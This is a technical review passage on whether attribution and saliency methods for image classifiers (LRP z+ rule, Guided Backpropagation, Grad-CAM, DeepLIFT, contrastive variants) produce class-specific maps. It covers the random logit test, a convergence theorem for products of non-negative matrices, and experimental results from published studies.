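Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, ran the test with Pearson correlation on 1,000 ImageNet images. They focused on a new method, SoftPullback. In a ReLU network, it follows the ordinary gradient, except that a neuron just below zero passes back part of the signal instead of none. A related method, PullbackAscent, changes the image in five steps along this signal and uses the total change as the map. GradientAscent does the same with the ordinary gradient.

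They report the absolute value of the mean correlation, along with the standard deviation of the signed scores. Positive and negative correlations can therefore cancel in the mean. The root mean square, $\sqrt{\text{mean}^2 + \text{SD}^2}$, avoids this and shows how strongly two maps typically correlate, whatever the sign. For ResNet-50, the results are:

| Method | Published score | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
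|---|---|---|---|
| GradientAscent | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.029 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gradient | 0.032 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.033 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SoftPullback | 0.062 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| PullbackAscent | 0.212 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

SoftPullback is far more class-sensitive than PullbackAscent by the published score, which is an average correlation between maps. However, it is the least class-sensitive method in the table by the root mean square of the correlations, because many of its map pairs have a fairly strong positive or negative correlation. On VGG, the root mean square is 0.34 for SoftPullback, 0.29 for the gradient and 0.19 for PullbackAscent. SoftPullback's low average therefore doesn't show that the maps in each pair are unrelated. Its high root mean square doesn't prove that it is worse either, because a strong negative correlation may be faithful.

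The near-zero mean for the plain gradient is what we would expect if the logit gradients of all classes roughly cancel out. It also suggests that the similarity Khakzar and colleagues saw by eye is not a general property of signed gradient maps.

GradientAscent has the best score in the table, but its maps may not be the best explanations. Satkiewicz and colleagues describe the image changes it produces as mostly noisy, and its maps were also among the least stable under small changes to the image. This seems to be a practical example of noise scoring well on the random logit test.

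They suggest that PullbackAscent scores poorly partly because it reuses features that several classes share. Their pictures make this plausible. When they targeted the class "ostrich" in photographs that contained no ostrich, the method reshaped existing structures into necks, eyes and beaks. However, the score alone can't show whether a method is legitimately reusing shared features or is insensitive to the class.

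### Transformers and other data

It is less clear whether the old ranking holds for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from them with a mechanism called attention. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested one, the Pyramid Vision Transformer, but the only established methods they compared were gradient-based ones and DeepLIFT. They didn't include Guided Backpropagation or the z+ rule, so their study can't show whether the methods that failed in 2020 also fail on transformers.

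*Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (Walter, Vreeken and Fischer, 2025) provides indirect evidence, since it does not include the random logit test. It shows nearly identical Guided Backpropagation maps for "coffee mug" and "beer glass". It also measures how much of each class's positive attribution fell in the correct quarter of 12,500 two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs.

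A method that ignores the class must average exactly 0.25 on this task if it gives any positive attribution. Its map is the same for all four classes, and the shares in the four quarters add up to 1. The scores were:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.27 |

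Guided Backpropagation's 0.35 on ResNet-50 shows that its maps depend somewhat on the class, but the maps for different classes could still be very similar. If the remaining 0.65 were spread evenly over the other quarters, the quarter totals for two classes would have a cosine similarity of 0.93. The same calculation gives a cosine similarity of 0.28 for Grad-CAM.

The methods rank in the same order on the transformer, but their scores differ much less and are all closer to chance. Guided Backpropagation is also harder to define on the transformer because it was designed for ReLUs, while standard vision transformers use a smoother function called GELU. Its result may therefore depend on how the software adapts the rule. The order differs slightly on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also uses GELU, where Guided Backpropagation scored 0.41 and gradient times input scored 0.40.

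Many newer evaluations don't measure class sensitivity. For example, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tests 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks, and finds that localisation varies with the architecture. But its five metrics cover faithfulness, localisation, stability and how concentrated a map is, so they don't show whether a method gives different maps for different classes.

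Random logit scores for medical images and non-image data seem to be rare, and the available results don't support ranking attribution methods on these data. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for attention-based models that combine several types of data, found no study that used a randomisation metric. It attributes this partly to the difficulty of choosing what to randomise and by how much. The random logit test avoids most of those choices, but users would still need a similarity measure that works for maps covering both words and pixels.

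## Why some methods give nearly the same map for every class

Sixt and colleagues traced most of the failures to a property of matrix multiplication. A method that passes down only positive relevance multiplies its starting signal by one non-negative matrix per layer, and multiplying by many such matrices turns every starting signal toward nearly the same direction. The class determines only the starting signal, so it has almost no influence on the finished map. Guided Backpropagation and some methods that combine activation maps also discard negative signals, but their failures need separate explanations.

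### The z+ rule as a chain of matrices

Suppose neuron $i$ receives the activations $h_j$ through the weights $w_{ij}$, so that each input contributes $w_{ij}h_j$. The z+ rule ignores the negative contributions and divides the neuron's relevance $R_i$ among the positive ones in proportion to their size. An input that feeds several neurons adds up its shares:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{[w_{ij}h_j]^+}{\sum_k [w_{ik}h_k]^+}\,R_i, \qquad [a]^+ = \max(a, 0)$$

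If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron, the z+ rule gives them shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 of the neuron's relevance. The basic LRP rule divides each contribution by the sum of all three, which is 2, so the shares are 1.5, 0.5 and −1.

The shares for one layer form a matrix $Z_l^+$. It has no negative entries, and each of its columns adds up to 1 because every neuron passes on all of its relevance. With $n$ layers, the map for class $k$ is

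$$\Phi_k = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\,(S_k\,e_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the logit and $e_k$ is a vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The matrices depend on the image and on the network's weights, but they are the same for every class. The map for class $k$ is therefore column $k$ of one fixed matrix, multiplied by the logit. Two classes can have different maps only if their columns point in different directions.

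The random walk in Excitation Backprop gives an intuition for what happens to these columns, whose entries are the probabilities of the walk's next step. If the layers are well connected, a walk that starts at "cat" and one that starts at "dog" soon have almost the same chance of passing through any given neuron.

### The convergence theorem

A matrix has rank 1 if all its columns are multiples of a single vector $c$. We can then write it as $c\gamma^{\top}$, and multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^{\top}v)$, which is again a multiple of $c$. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices $A_1A_2A_3\cdots$ converges to a rank-1 matrix under the following conditions:

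- The matrices approach a limit. If they come in several sizes, this applies to each size separately.
- Their sizes fit together and stay below some bound.
- Neither the matrices nor the limit have a column of zeros.
- No two columns of the limit are orthogonal.

If the z+ chain has converged in this way, changing the class can only change the scale of the map, or its sign if one logit is negative. Normalising the maps removes the difference in scale.

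The proof can be pictured geometrically. The columns of $A_1$ have no negative entries, so they span a cone within the region where all coordinates are positive or zero. Each column of $A_1A_2$ is a sum of the columns of $A_1$ with non-negative weights, so it lies in the same cone. Multiplying by each further matrix gives a cone inside the previous one. The conditions ensure that the cone shrinks to a single direction.

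To make this precise, let $s_n$ be the smallest cosine similarity between any two columns of $A_1\cdots A_n$, and let $v_i$ be those columns, scaled to length 1. If two columns of the next product combine them with weights $a_i$ and $b_j$, then

$$s_{n+1} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \cos(v_i, v_j)}{\sum_i a_i\,\sum_j b_j} \;\ge\; s_n$$

The middle term is a weighted average of cosines that are all at least $s_n$. This step needs non-negative weights, since an average with negative weights could fall below its smallest term. The sequence $s_n$ therefore never decreases, and because it can't exceed 1, it converges. Sixt and colleagues show that the limit must be 1, because otherwise $s_n$ would keep growing by at least a fixed factor, which is impossible.

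The last lines of the proof mention another exception, which the theorem's wording leaves out, where a column of the limit has only one non-zero entry. For example, as the matrix with columns (1, 0) and (1, 2) is raised to higher powers, the cosine between its columns rises from 0.45 to only about 0.71, so the columns do not align. This exception does not matter for the z+ rule, because the columns of its matrices all add up to 1.

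### A two-class example

Suppose a network has two classes and two pixels, and every layer has the same matrix:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{bmatrix}$$

| Layers | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

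The angle between the two maps shrinks from 90 degrees to 23, then 4.6, then 0.9. A single minus sign can prevent this:

$$B = \begin{bmatrix}0.6 & -0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{bmatrix}$$

This matrix rotates and shortens both vectors, and their cosine similarity stays at 0 after any number of layers.

But negative entries don't always help. If both off-diagonal entries are −0.4, the similarities are −0.923, −0.997 and −0.9999. The two maps then show the same pattern with opposite signs, which is no more informative about the class.

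For matrices whose columns add up to 1, we can also bound the speed of convergence. The overlap of two columns is the sum, over all rows, of the smaller of their two entries. If every pair of columns overlaps by at least $\delta$, one layer reduces the L1 difference between two relevance vectors with equal totals to at most $1-\delta$ of its previous size. In matrix $A$ the overlap is 0.8, so the difference falls from 2 to 0.4, 0.08 and 0.016. With an overlap of only 0.3, 15 layers would still leave less than 0.5% of the original difference.

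### From the theorem to real networks

The theorem is about infinite products, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product were parallel up to rounding error. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly. Chains with a limited weight on negative entries also converged.

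The simulation treated every convolution as 1 by 1 and so ignored positions in the image. In a real network, a 1-by-1 convolution never moves relevance from one position to another. The matrix columns for different positions are then orthogonal, a case the theorem excludes, and convergence happens only among the channels at each position. Overlapping kernels, such as 3-by-3, spread relevance across positions, though more slowly than a fully connected layer. In ResNet-50, the last group of convolutions works on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, and three 3-by-3 convolutions in a row cover a region seven positions wide. Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence across the whole image in these layers.

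The theorem also covers Deep Taylor Decomposition, because that method's rules produce only non-negative matrices. Another rule weights positive contributions by $\alpha$ and negative ones by $\beta$, so its matrix is $\alpha Z^+ - \beta Z^-$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ this is the z+ rule, but any positive $\beta$ introduces negative entries, so the theorem no longer applies.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a practical reason for preferring the z+ rule. The version with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ worked well on CaffeNet, but the z+ rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Part of that stability may come from the convergence, since a map that hardly changes with its starting signal will look stable.

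**PatternAttribution.** The argument for this method is partly empirical. It builds on a related method, PatternNet, which replaces each weight vector $w$ with an estimated signal direction

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w}{w^{\top}\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}[h]$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. Multiplying repeatedly by a covariance matrix turns almost any vector towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, and this formula performs one such multiplication. The estimated directions within a layer therefore tend to be similar. For almost all layers of VGG-16, the largest singular value of the matrix of directions was more than six times the second largest, which means that one direction dominates.

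PatternAttribution multiplies these directions elementwise by the original weights. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the resulting chain must converge, so they measured its singular values and found that one direction was more dominant than with the weights alone. They acknowledge examining only one set of pattern matrices.

### Why gradients and DeepLIFT escape

An ordinary gradient is also a product of one matrix per layer:

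$$\nabla_x S_k = W_1^{\top}M_1\,W_2^{\top}M_2 \cdots W_n^{\top}e_k$$

Each $M_l$ is a diagonal matrix that sets the signal to zero wherever the ReLU was inactive. The weights $W_l$ have both signs, so nothing confines the columns to a shrinking cone. The same holds for gradient times input, and therefore for the basic LRP rule. Methods that average gradients, like Integrated Gradients, or treat the network as a black box, like occlusion, don't use a chain of non-negative matrices either.

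DeepLIFT is more interesting because it does keep positive and negative relevance apart. Its rule for a linear layer splits the weights into a positive part $W^+$ and a negative part $W^-$:

$$r^{+}_{l} = M_{>0}\odot\big(W^{+\top} r^{+}_{l+1} + W^{-\top} r^{-}_{l+1}\big)$$

The mask $M_{>0}$ selects the inputs whose activation is above its reference value. The rule for $r^-$ is analogous. The second term lets negative relevance from the layer above affect the positive relevance below, which brings the signs of the weights back into the calculation.

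To test whether this mixing prevents convergence, Sixt and colleagues removed it. In their ablation, positive relevance passes only through $W^+$ and negative relevance only through $W^-$. The positive chain is then a product of non-negative matrices. The negative chain behaves the same way, because multiplying two matrices with no positive entries gives a matrix with no negative entries. In theory, both chains should converge, and the altered method did converge.

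Matrix $B$ gives a small example of the effect. If we ignore the masks, the full rule multiplies by $B$ at each layer and the two class vectors stay at right angles. Without mixing, the positive chain uses only the positive part of $B$, which has 0.6 on the diagonal and a single 0.4 off it. The cosine similarity of the two class vectors rises to 0.55, 0.80 and 0.89 after one, two and three layers.

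### Cosine similarity convergence

The random logit test compares only finished maps, so it can't show where in the network the class information disappears. Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence (CSC) to trace this layer by layer:

1. Choose a layer $k$ and replace its relevance with a vector of random Gaussian numbers, $v_1$.
2. Send $v_1$ back through the network with the method's usual rules.
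3. Do the same with a second random vector, $v_2$.
4. At each lower layer, compute the cosine similarity of the two resulting relevance vectors.

If the matrices between the two layers multiply to a rank-1 matrix, both vectors end up on the same line and their similarity is 1, ignoring signs. Comparing the product's two largest singular values would also test for this, but that matrix is very large. The main experiment used 200 images with five random vectors each, which gave 1,000 paths through the network.

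| Method | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule | none |
| DeepLIFT | none |
| z+ rule | among the fastest |
| PatternNet | among the fastest |
| DeepLIFT without mixing | among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | slower, but still exponential |
| LRP with α = 5, β = 4 | weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |

Apart from the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, the methods generally reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The ablated DeepLIFT had numerical problems in the first layers of ResNet-50, where its similarity came out as 0. A network doesn't need to be very deep for similarity to be high. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the median for the z+ rule was above 0.999999.

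In convolutional layers, CSC compares the two vectors separately at each position in the image, and Sixt and colleagues report the median. A value near 1 therefore means that the channels at a position have a fixed pattern, but the amount of relevance at each position can still vary. Some composite LRP rules have a CSC close to 1 and still move their highlight from one object to another.

### Composite LRP rules

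A composite rule uses different LRP rules in different parts of the network. A common version uses the basic rule in the final fully connected layers and, in the convolutional layers, a rule that favours positive contributions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, such combinations produce empirically more faithful maps than any single rule.

CSC shows why using different rules for the fully connected and convolutional layers helps only in part. On VGG-16, the random vectors did not converge in the fully connected layers, where the basic rule preserves the signs, but they began to converge as soon as the convolutional rule was applied. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the upper layers can make a region stronger or weaker but cannot change which details stand out within it.

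For example, suppose the fully connected layers assign 8 units of relevance to the cat's position and 2 to the dog's when explaining "cat", and the reverse when explaining "dog". Let $p$ and $q$ be the fixed patterns that the convolutional layers produce at the two positions. The maps are $8p + 2q$ and $2p + 8q$. If $p$ and $q$ don't overlap and have equal length, the cosine similarity of the maps is 32/68, or 0.47. This would look like a good result on the random logit test, and the emphasis does move from one animal to the other. But the outlines of the cat's ears and whiskers belong to $p$ and have the same shape in both maps, so they provide no evidence about which details favour "cat".

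ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutions can mix relevance across the whole grid. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite rule did not prevent global convergence in this network.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tested composite rules on two-by-two photo grids like those of Walter and colleagues. For the convolutional layers they used the $\gamma$ rule, which adds $\gamma$ times each weight's positive part to that weight before dividing up the relevance. With $\gamma = 0$ it is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the z+ rule. Localisation was poor for $\gamma$ up to 0.01, especially at the input. Higher values, including the z+ limit, worked well on both VGG19 and ResNet152.

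The rule with the convergence problem localised best, perhaps surprisingly. Rao and colleagues explain that passing back only positive contributions preserves the signs that the final layers assigned. The basic rule gets these signs largely right near the output, so the map at the input keeps a good coarse layout. They add that such maps neglect the negative contributions in the intermediate layers. This agrees with the account of VGG-16 above.

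The good result on ResNet152 is harder to reconcile with the convergence on ResNet-50. Part of the reason may be that the task only requires relevance to fall in the correct quarter of the grid. The grids were also 448 pixels wide, so the last convolutions worked on 14 by 14 positions, and relevance had to spread further before the quarters mixed.

### Guided Backpropagation

The theorem doesn't apply to Guided Backpropagation because the method removes negative signals at every ReLU, so the signal at one layer is no longer a fixed matrix times the signal at the layer above. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains mathematically why the method tends to reconstruct the image.

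They start with a small random network in which one convolutional layer with a ReLU feeds directly into the logits. Let $y_j$ be a patch of the image, $w_i$ a filter, and $V_{ij,k}$ the weight from filter $i$ at patch $j$ to class $k$. All weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0. The part of the Guided Backpropagation map that belongs to patch $j$ is proportional to

$$\sum_i [V_{ij,k}]^+\; w_i\;\mathbb{1}(w_i\cdot y_j > 0)$$

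where the last factor is 1 if the filter responded to the patch and 0 otherwise. With many filters, the sum approaches its average. The first factor is never negative, and its average is the same positive number for every class. The filters that respond to a patch resemble it on average, because their differences from it cancel out. The sum therefore points in the direction of the patch itself, whatever the class. Putting the patches together gives approximately the original image, although this calculation preserves each patch's pattern and not its contrast.

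The ordinary gradient keeps both the positive and negative values of $V_{ij,k}$. These weights average to zero, so no copy of the patch builds up, and the map looks like noise that changes with the class. Deconvnet also gives noise in this small network, because it includes the filters that did not respond. Max-pooling keeps only the strongest response in each small area, so adding it mostly selects filters that did respond, and Deconvnet then behaves much like Guided Backpropagation.

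Small filters are important for this effect. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each "filter" covers the whole image, and far more of them are needed. For an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons still gave a worse picture of the image than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

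The argument for trained networks is less rigorous. Trained convolutional layers block many patches, particularly those without edges, so the map recovers only part of the image. Let $g_m$ be the modified gradient of neuron $m$ in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The map for class $k$ is a sum of these vectors with non-negative coefficients. If all the $g_m$ are nearly the same, any such sum has nearly the same direction. Nie and colleagues infer this similarity from the similar histograms of two neurons' weights. This is weak evidence, since two neurons with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have identical histograms but respond to different inputs.

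Their experiments are more convincing:

- On 10,000 ImageNet images, the average distance between the maps of two random classes was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or Deconvnet. This held for both a trained and a random VGG-16.
- A barely visible change to a photograph of a panda made the network predict "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.
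- When they loaded trained weights only up to the last group of convolutions and left the later layers random, the Guided Backpropagation map was nearly the same as for the fully trained network.

The third result is especially informative because the fully connected layers do much of the work of telling classes apart.

### Adding up only positive gradients

Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad also discard signs, though they don't use a long chain of modified rules. In a Grad-CAM map, the class affects only the weights $\alpha_k$ of the activation maps. If no weight can be negative, the maps for all classes lie in the same cone, and a channel that is evidence against a class can't be subtracted from that class's map.

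Suppose one channel responds to the dog in a picture and another to the cat. For "dog", the gradients in each channel have a Gaussian distribution across positions, with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 0.1 in the first channel and −0.1 in the second. For "cat", the averages are swapped. Grad-CAM uses these averages as weights, so the two classes have exactly opposite weights before the final ReLU. Setting negative gradients to zero before averaging changes the weights to about (0.45, 0.35) for "dog" and (0.35, 0.45) for "cat", which have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Averaging the absolute values of the gradients instead gives both classes the same weights.

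In real networks the effect also depends on the activations. Khakzar and colleagues summed their absolute-value version of Grad-CAM over several layers, and the maps for the most and least likely classes had a HOG correlation of 0.92. The same sum without the activations had a correlation of only 0.36, even though it also ignored signs. At single layers, the version without activations scored between 0.29 and 0.43. Judging by eye, Khakzar and colleagues still thought the maps made without activations showed the prominent objects whatever the class. The scores suggest that discarding signs reduces class specificity most when a method also multiplies by activations that all classes share.

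### Replies from LRP's developers

Researchers who helped develop LRP have disputed how much the convergence matters in practice. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tested ten methods on a network that answers questions about artificial images of geometric objects. For simple questions about one object, a good map should place most of its relevance on that object. LRP placed 85% there on average, against 71% for Integrated Gradients, 58% for Guided Backpropagation, 49% for the gradient and 9% for Grad-CAM. The best LRP version used the z+ rule in every hidden layer, and composite versions did equally well or slightly worse.

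Arras and colleagues say they could not confirm that convergence harmed the maps in their 12-layer network, and suggest that it may matter mainly in much deeper networks. The CIFAR-10 result counts against this, because that network had only six layers.

Their benchmark also does not test class sensitivity. The question is an input to the network, so changing it changes the activations and therefore the matrices $Z_l^+$. This means two questions can produce different maps even if the matrix product has rank 1 for each of them. A random logit test would keep the image and the question fixed and explain another of the 28 possible answers. Arras and colleagues explained only the predicted answer, so LRP could reach its high accuracy even if its maps did not depend on which answer was explained.

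They also argue that similar maps are unsurprising for an ordinary image classifier. Such a network detects the important features in much the same way for every class, and only the last layer combines them into separate scores. They think class discrimination may be a "slightly overstated goal" for networks trained on ImageNet. But if a network can tell two classes apart, its last layer must use the shared features differently for each, and a map that ignores this difference leaves out part of the explanation.

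Binder and colleagues make a related argument when defending methods that do badly under parameter randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the upper layers can't make it relevant, so flat areas such as grass or the surface of a lake should stay irrelevant however the upper layers change. They also prove that strong activations tend to dominate a randomly weighted sum. If two groups of inputs are equally large but one is at least ten times as active, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of matching a positive contribution from the stronger one.

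The point about unresponsive pixels also applies when the class changes. It justifies some similarity between maps, but not near-identity, because the remaining pixels can still favour different classes. The result about strong activations assumes random weights, but the weights for another class are learned.

Binder and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies and measured how much the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants beat gradient-based methods on this test. This is consistent with the convergence result, because a map that marks the most active parts of a photograph can find regions that matter for the predicted class, particularly if there is only one main object, and still be the same for every other class.

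*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) describes LRP in terms of the same matrices. It sorts the rules by whether the columns of each matrix add up to 1, and finds that most existing rules, including the z+ rule, meet this condition. The condition keeps the total relevance constant from layer to layer, but it doesn't prevent the maps of different classes from becoming nearly the same, since the columns of matrix $A$ also add up to 1.

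## Explanations that subtract the maps of other classes

An attribution map for "cat" shows what supports that class, but a user may want to know what supports "cat" over "dog". In the classifier with three features, the first feature adds 2 to both logits, so it helps to explain why the "cat" logit is high but not why the network chose "cat" over "dog". Subtracting the "dog" map (2, −2, 2) from the "cat" map (2, 2, −1) gives (0, 4, −3), whose entries add up to 1, the difference between the two logits.

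Wang and Wang argue that people who ask why a classifier chose a class usually want to know why it didn't choose another. A map made by subtracting the maps of other classes, called a contrastive explanation, addresses that question. It also tends to do well on the random logit test, because it leaves out evidence that the classes share.

### Contrastive Excitation Backprop

Zhang and colleagues introduced Excitation Backprop and proposed a contrastive version of it in the same paper. For each class, they imagine a second output neuron with the same incoming weights but opposite signs. If the real neuron detects elephants, the imaginary one detects "non-elephant", and whatever lowers the elephant score raises the non-elephant score.

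Let $u_k$ be the shares of relevance that the top layer passes down for class $k$, and $\bar u_k$ the shares for its imaginary opposite. If $Z$ is the product of the matrices for the layers below, the contrastive map is

$$\Phi_k = \max\big(0,\ Z u_k - Z\bar u_k\big) = \max\big(0,\ Z(u_k - \bar u_k)\big)$$

The second form needs only one backward pass. In the three-feature classifier, $u$ is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for "cat" and (0.5, 0, 0.5) for "dog", and their cosine similarity is 0.5. The differences $u - \bar u$ are (0.5, 0.5, −1) and (0.5, −1, 0.5), and their cosine similarity is −0.5. The subtraction restores the negative evidence that the plain rule discards, but only at the top layer.

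Zhang and colleagues tested both versions with the pointing game. In their difficult images, the target covers less than a quarter of the picture and appears with at least one other kind of object.

| Difficult images | Network | Plain (%) | Contrastive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | VGG-16 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| PASCAL VOC | GoogleNet | 60.4 | 72.3 |
| COCO | VGG-16 | 32.5 | 44.2 |
| COCO | GoogleNet | 37.1 | 48.3 |

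Rebuffi and colleagues later found a similar gain for ResNet-50 on the difficult VOC images, from 71.5% to 82.2%, using the best layer for each version.

The gain depends on subtracting maps with equal totals. When Zhang and colleagues removed the factor that makes each neuron's shares add up to 1, GoogleNet's accuracy on the difficult VOC images fell from 72.3% to 41.6%. Rescaling the two finished maps to equal totals before the subtraction raised accuracy to 58.1%, still below the plain method's.

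The contrastive map also did worse at locating a single large object, because it usually highlights only the object's most distinctive part. On ImageNet, the error rate for drawing a box around the main object rose from 38.7% to 57.0%.

### Contrastive LRP

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied the same idea to LRP with the z+ rule. They tried two versions of the opposite class. One reverses the weights, as Zhang and colleagues did. The other spreads the target's score evenly over all the other classes. If $m_k$ is the map that results from starting with one unit of relevance at class $k$, this version gives

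$$\Phi_t = \max\Big(0,\ S_t\Big(m_t - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{s\neq t} m_s\Big)\Big)$$

Both parts start with the same amount of relevance, and LRP keeps that amount constant, so they need no rescaling.

In photographs of zebras and elephants together, the plain LRP maps for both classes covered both animals, while each contrastive map covered the right one. Gu and colleagues also replaced the 9-by-9 patch around each map's highest point with average pixel values and measured how much the true class's activation fell. On VGG-16, the fall was 0.371 for plain LRP, 0.384 and 0.391 for the contrastive versions, and 0.081 for a random patch. Guided Backpropagation produced the largest fall, 0.448, even though its maps barely depend on the class, so a high score on this test is weak evidence of class sensitivity.

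Penalising every other class equally can make the map highlight the wrong input. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) gives a small example in which this happens because the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of the neuron that mattered most. Its method instead starts the backward pass from the derivatives of the target's probability. For the "cat" example, contrastive LRP starts with 3 at "cat" and −1.5 at each of "dog" and "car". The softmax gradient method starts with 0.20 at "cat", −0.19 at "dog" and −0.01 at "car", so nearly all of the penalty falls on "dog", the stronger competitor. The method still did poorly when the target filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it.

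### Weighted contrast

Wang and Wang apply similar weights to a wide range of attribution methods. They subtract the other classes' maps in proportion to a softmax over the remaining logits:

$$\Phi_t^{\text{weighted}} = \Phi_t - \sum_{s\neq t} q_s\,\Phi_s, \qquad q_s = \frac{e^{S_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{S_k}}$$

For "cat", the weights are 0.95 for "dog" and 0.05 for "car", and the result is (0.19, 3.91, −2.95).

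Since $q_s$ equals $P_s/(1-P_t)$, the weighted contrast of logit gradients is the gradient of the target's probability divided by $P_t(1-P_t)$, so the two maps differ only in scale. The same is true of gradient times input and of Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, so all three contrasts can be computed without a separate map for every class.

Wang and Wang compared this with two simpler schemes on 200 bird species. Mean contrast, which subtracts the plain average of the other maps, hardly changed the Grad-CAM maps. Max contrast subtracts only the map of the highest-scoring other species, so the maps for the top two species are exact opposites and contain no information about the third.

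In their main test, they kept only the positive or only the negative regions of a map and blurred the rest of the image. They then measured the runner-up's share of the probability that it and the top class have between them. Keeping the runner-up's positive regions should raise this share, and keeping its negative regions should lower it. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test in their reproducibility review with their own code, blurring equal numbers of pixels for both kinds of map. The results for Grad-CAM on the bird images were:

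| Runner-up's share | Wang and Wang | Eriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| original image | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| positive regions, logit map | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| positive regions, weighted map | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| negative regions, logit map | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| negative regions, weighted map | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The logit map's negative regions raised the share instead of lowering it, while the weighted map behaved as it should in both studies.

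Eriksson and colleagues also reproduced an experiment that changes ImageNet photographs slightly in the direction of each map. Weighted and max contrast raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy, while the plain gradient and mean contrast raised the logit. To get these results, they had to correct a published equation and allow changes three times as large as the original paper stated, a value they learned from Wang and Wang. They could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps. Theirs had much larger negative areas, presumably because the original paper did not describe how its heatmaps were drawn.

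On vision transformers, Grad-CAM mostly gave meaningless maps, with or without the contrast. A method that follows the attention weights back through the layers worked better, and in one photograph it separated the rice from the noodles.

Their main criticism is that the good results are "very expected", because the tests measure success by the same probability used to build the weighted map. This makes the comparison with logit maps somewhat unfair. But the blurring results are still evidence that the weighted maps aren't just noise, since blurring arbitrary regions would not reliably move the share in the right direction.

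### Meta-saliency

Meta-saliency, the small training step that Rebuffi and colleagues take before computing a map, changes the network instead of subtracting maps. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell_k$ for the training loss with class $k$ as the correct label, the weights after the step are

$$\theta'_k = \theta - 2\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_k(\theta, x)$$

The formula comes from approximating the gradient of a loss measured after a small training step. The class-sensitivity test used $\epsilon = 0.001$. The method requires one extra forward and backward pass and works with any attribution method.

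This complicates the random logit test, because the two maps now come from different networks. The changes to these networks can also differ greatly in size. The derivative of the loss with respect to the explained class's logit is $P_k - 1$. This derivative is −0.01 if the network gives the target a probability of 0.99, but almost −1 for a very unlikely comparison class, so the training step is roughly 100 times larger for the comparison class. Its map may look different mainly because the network has changed. Computing both maps on the same altered network would show how much of the difference comes from the class itself.

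### Why subtraction lowers the score almost by construction

Suppose a method gives maps $\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_K$ for $K$ classes, and someone subtracts their average $\bar\Phi$ from each. The residues $r_k = \Phi_k - \bar\Phi$ add up to zero, so for any target $t$

$$0 = r_t\cdot\sum_{k} r_k = \lVert r_t\rVert^2 + \sum_{c\neq t} r_t\cdot r_c$$

If the residues all have the same length, dividing by the square of that length shows that the cosine similarities between $r_t$ and the other $K-1$ residues add up to −1. Their average is therefore $-1/(K-1)$, as for logit gradients that cancel out. The average is −1 for two classes, −0.11 for ten and about −0.001 for 1,000. The random logit test estimates this average when it draws the comparison class at random. Mean contrast gives the same score because it equals $r_t$ multiplied by $K/(K-1)$.

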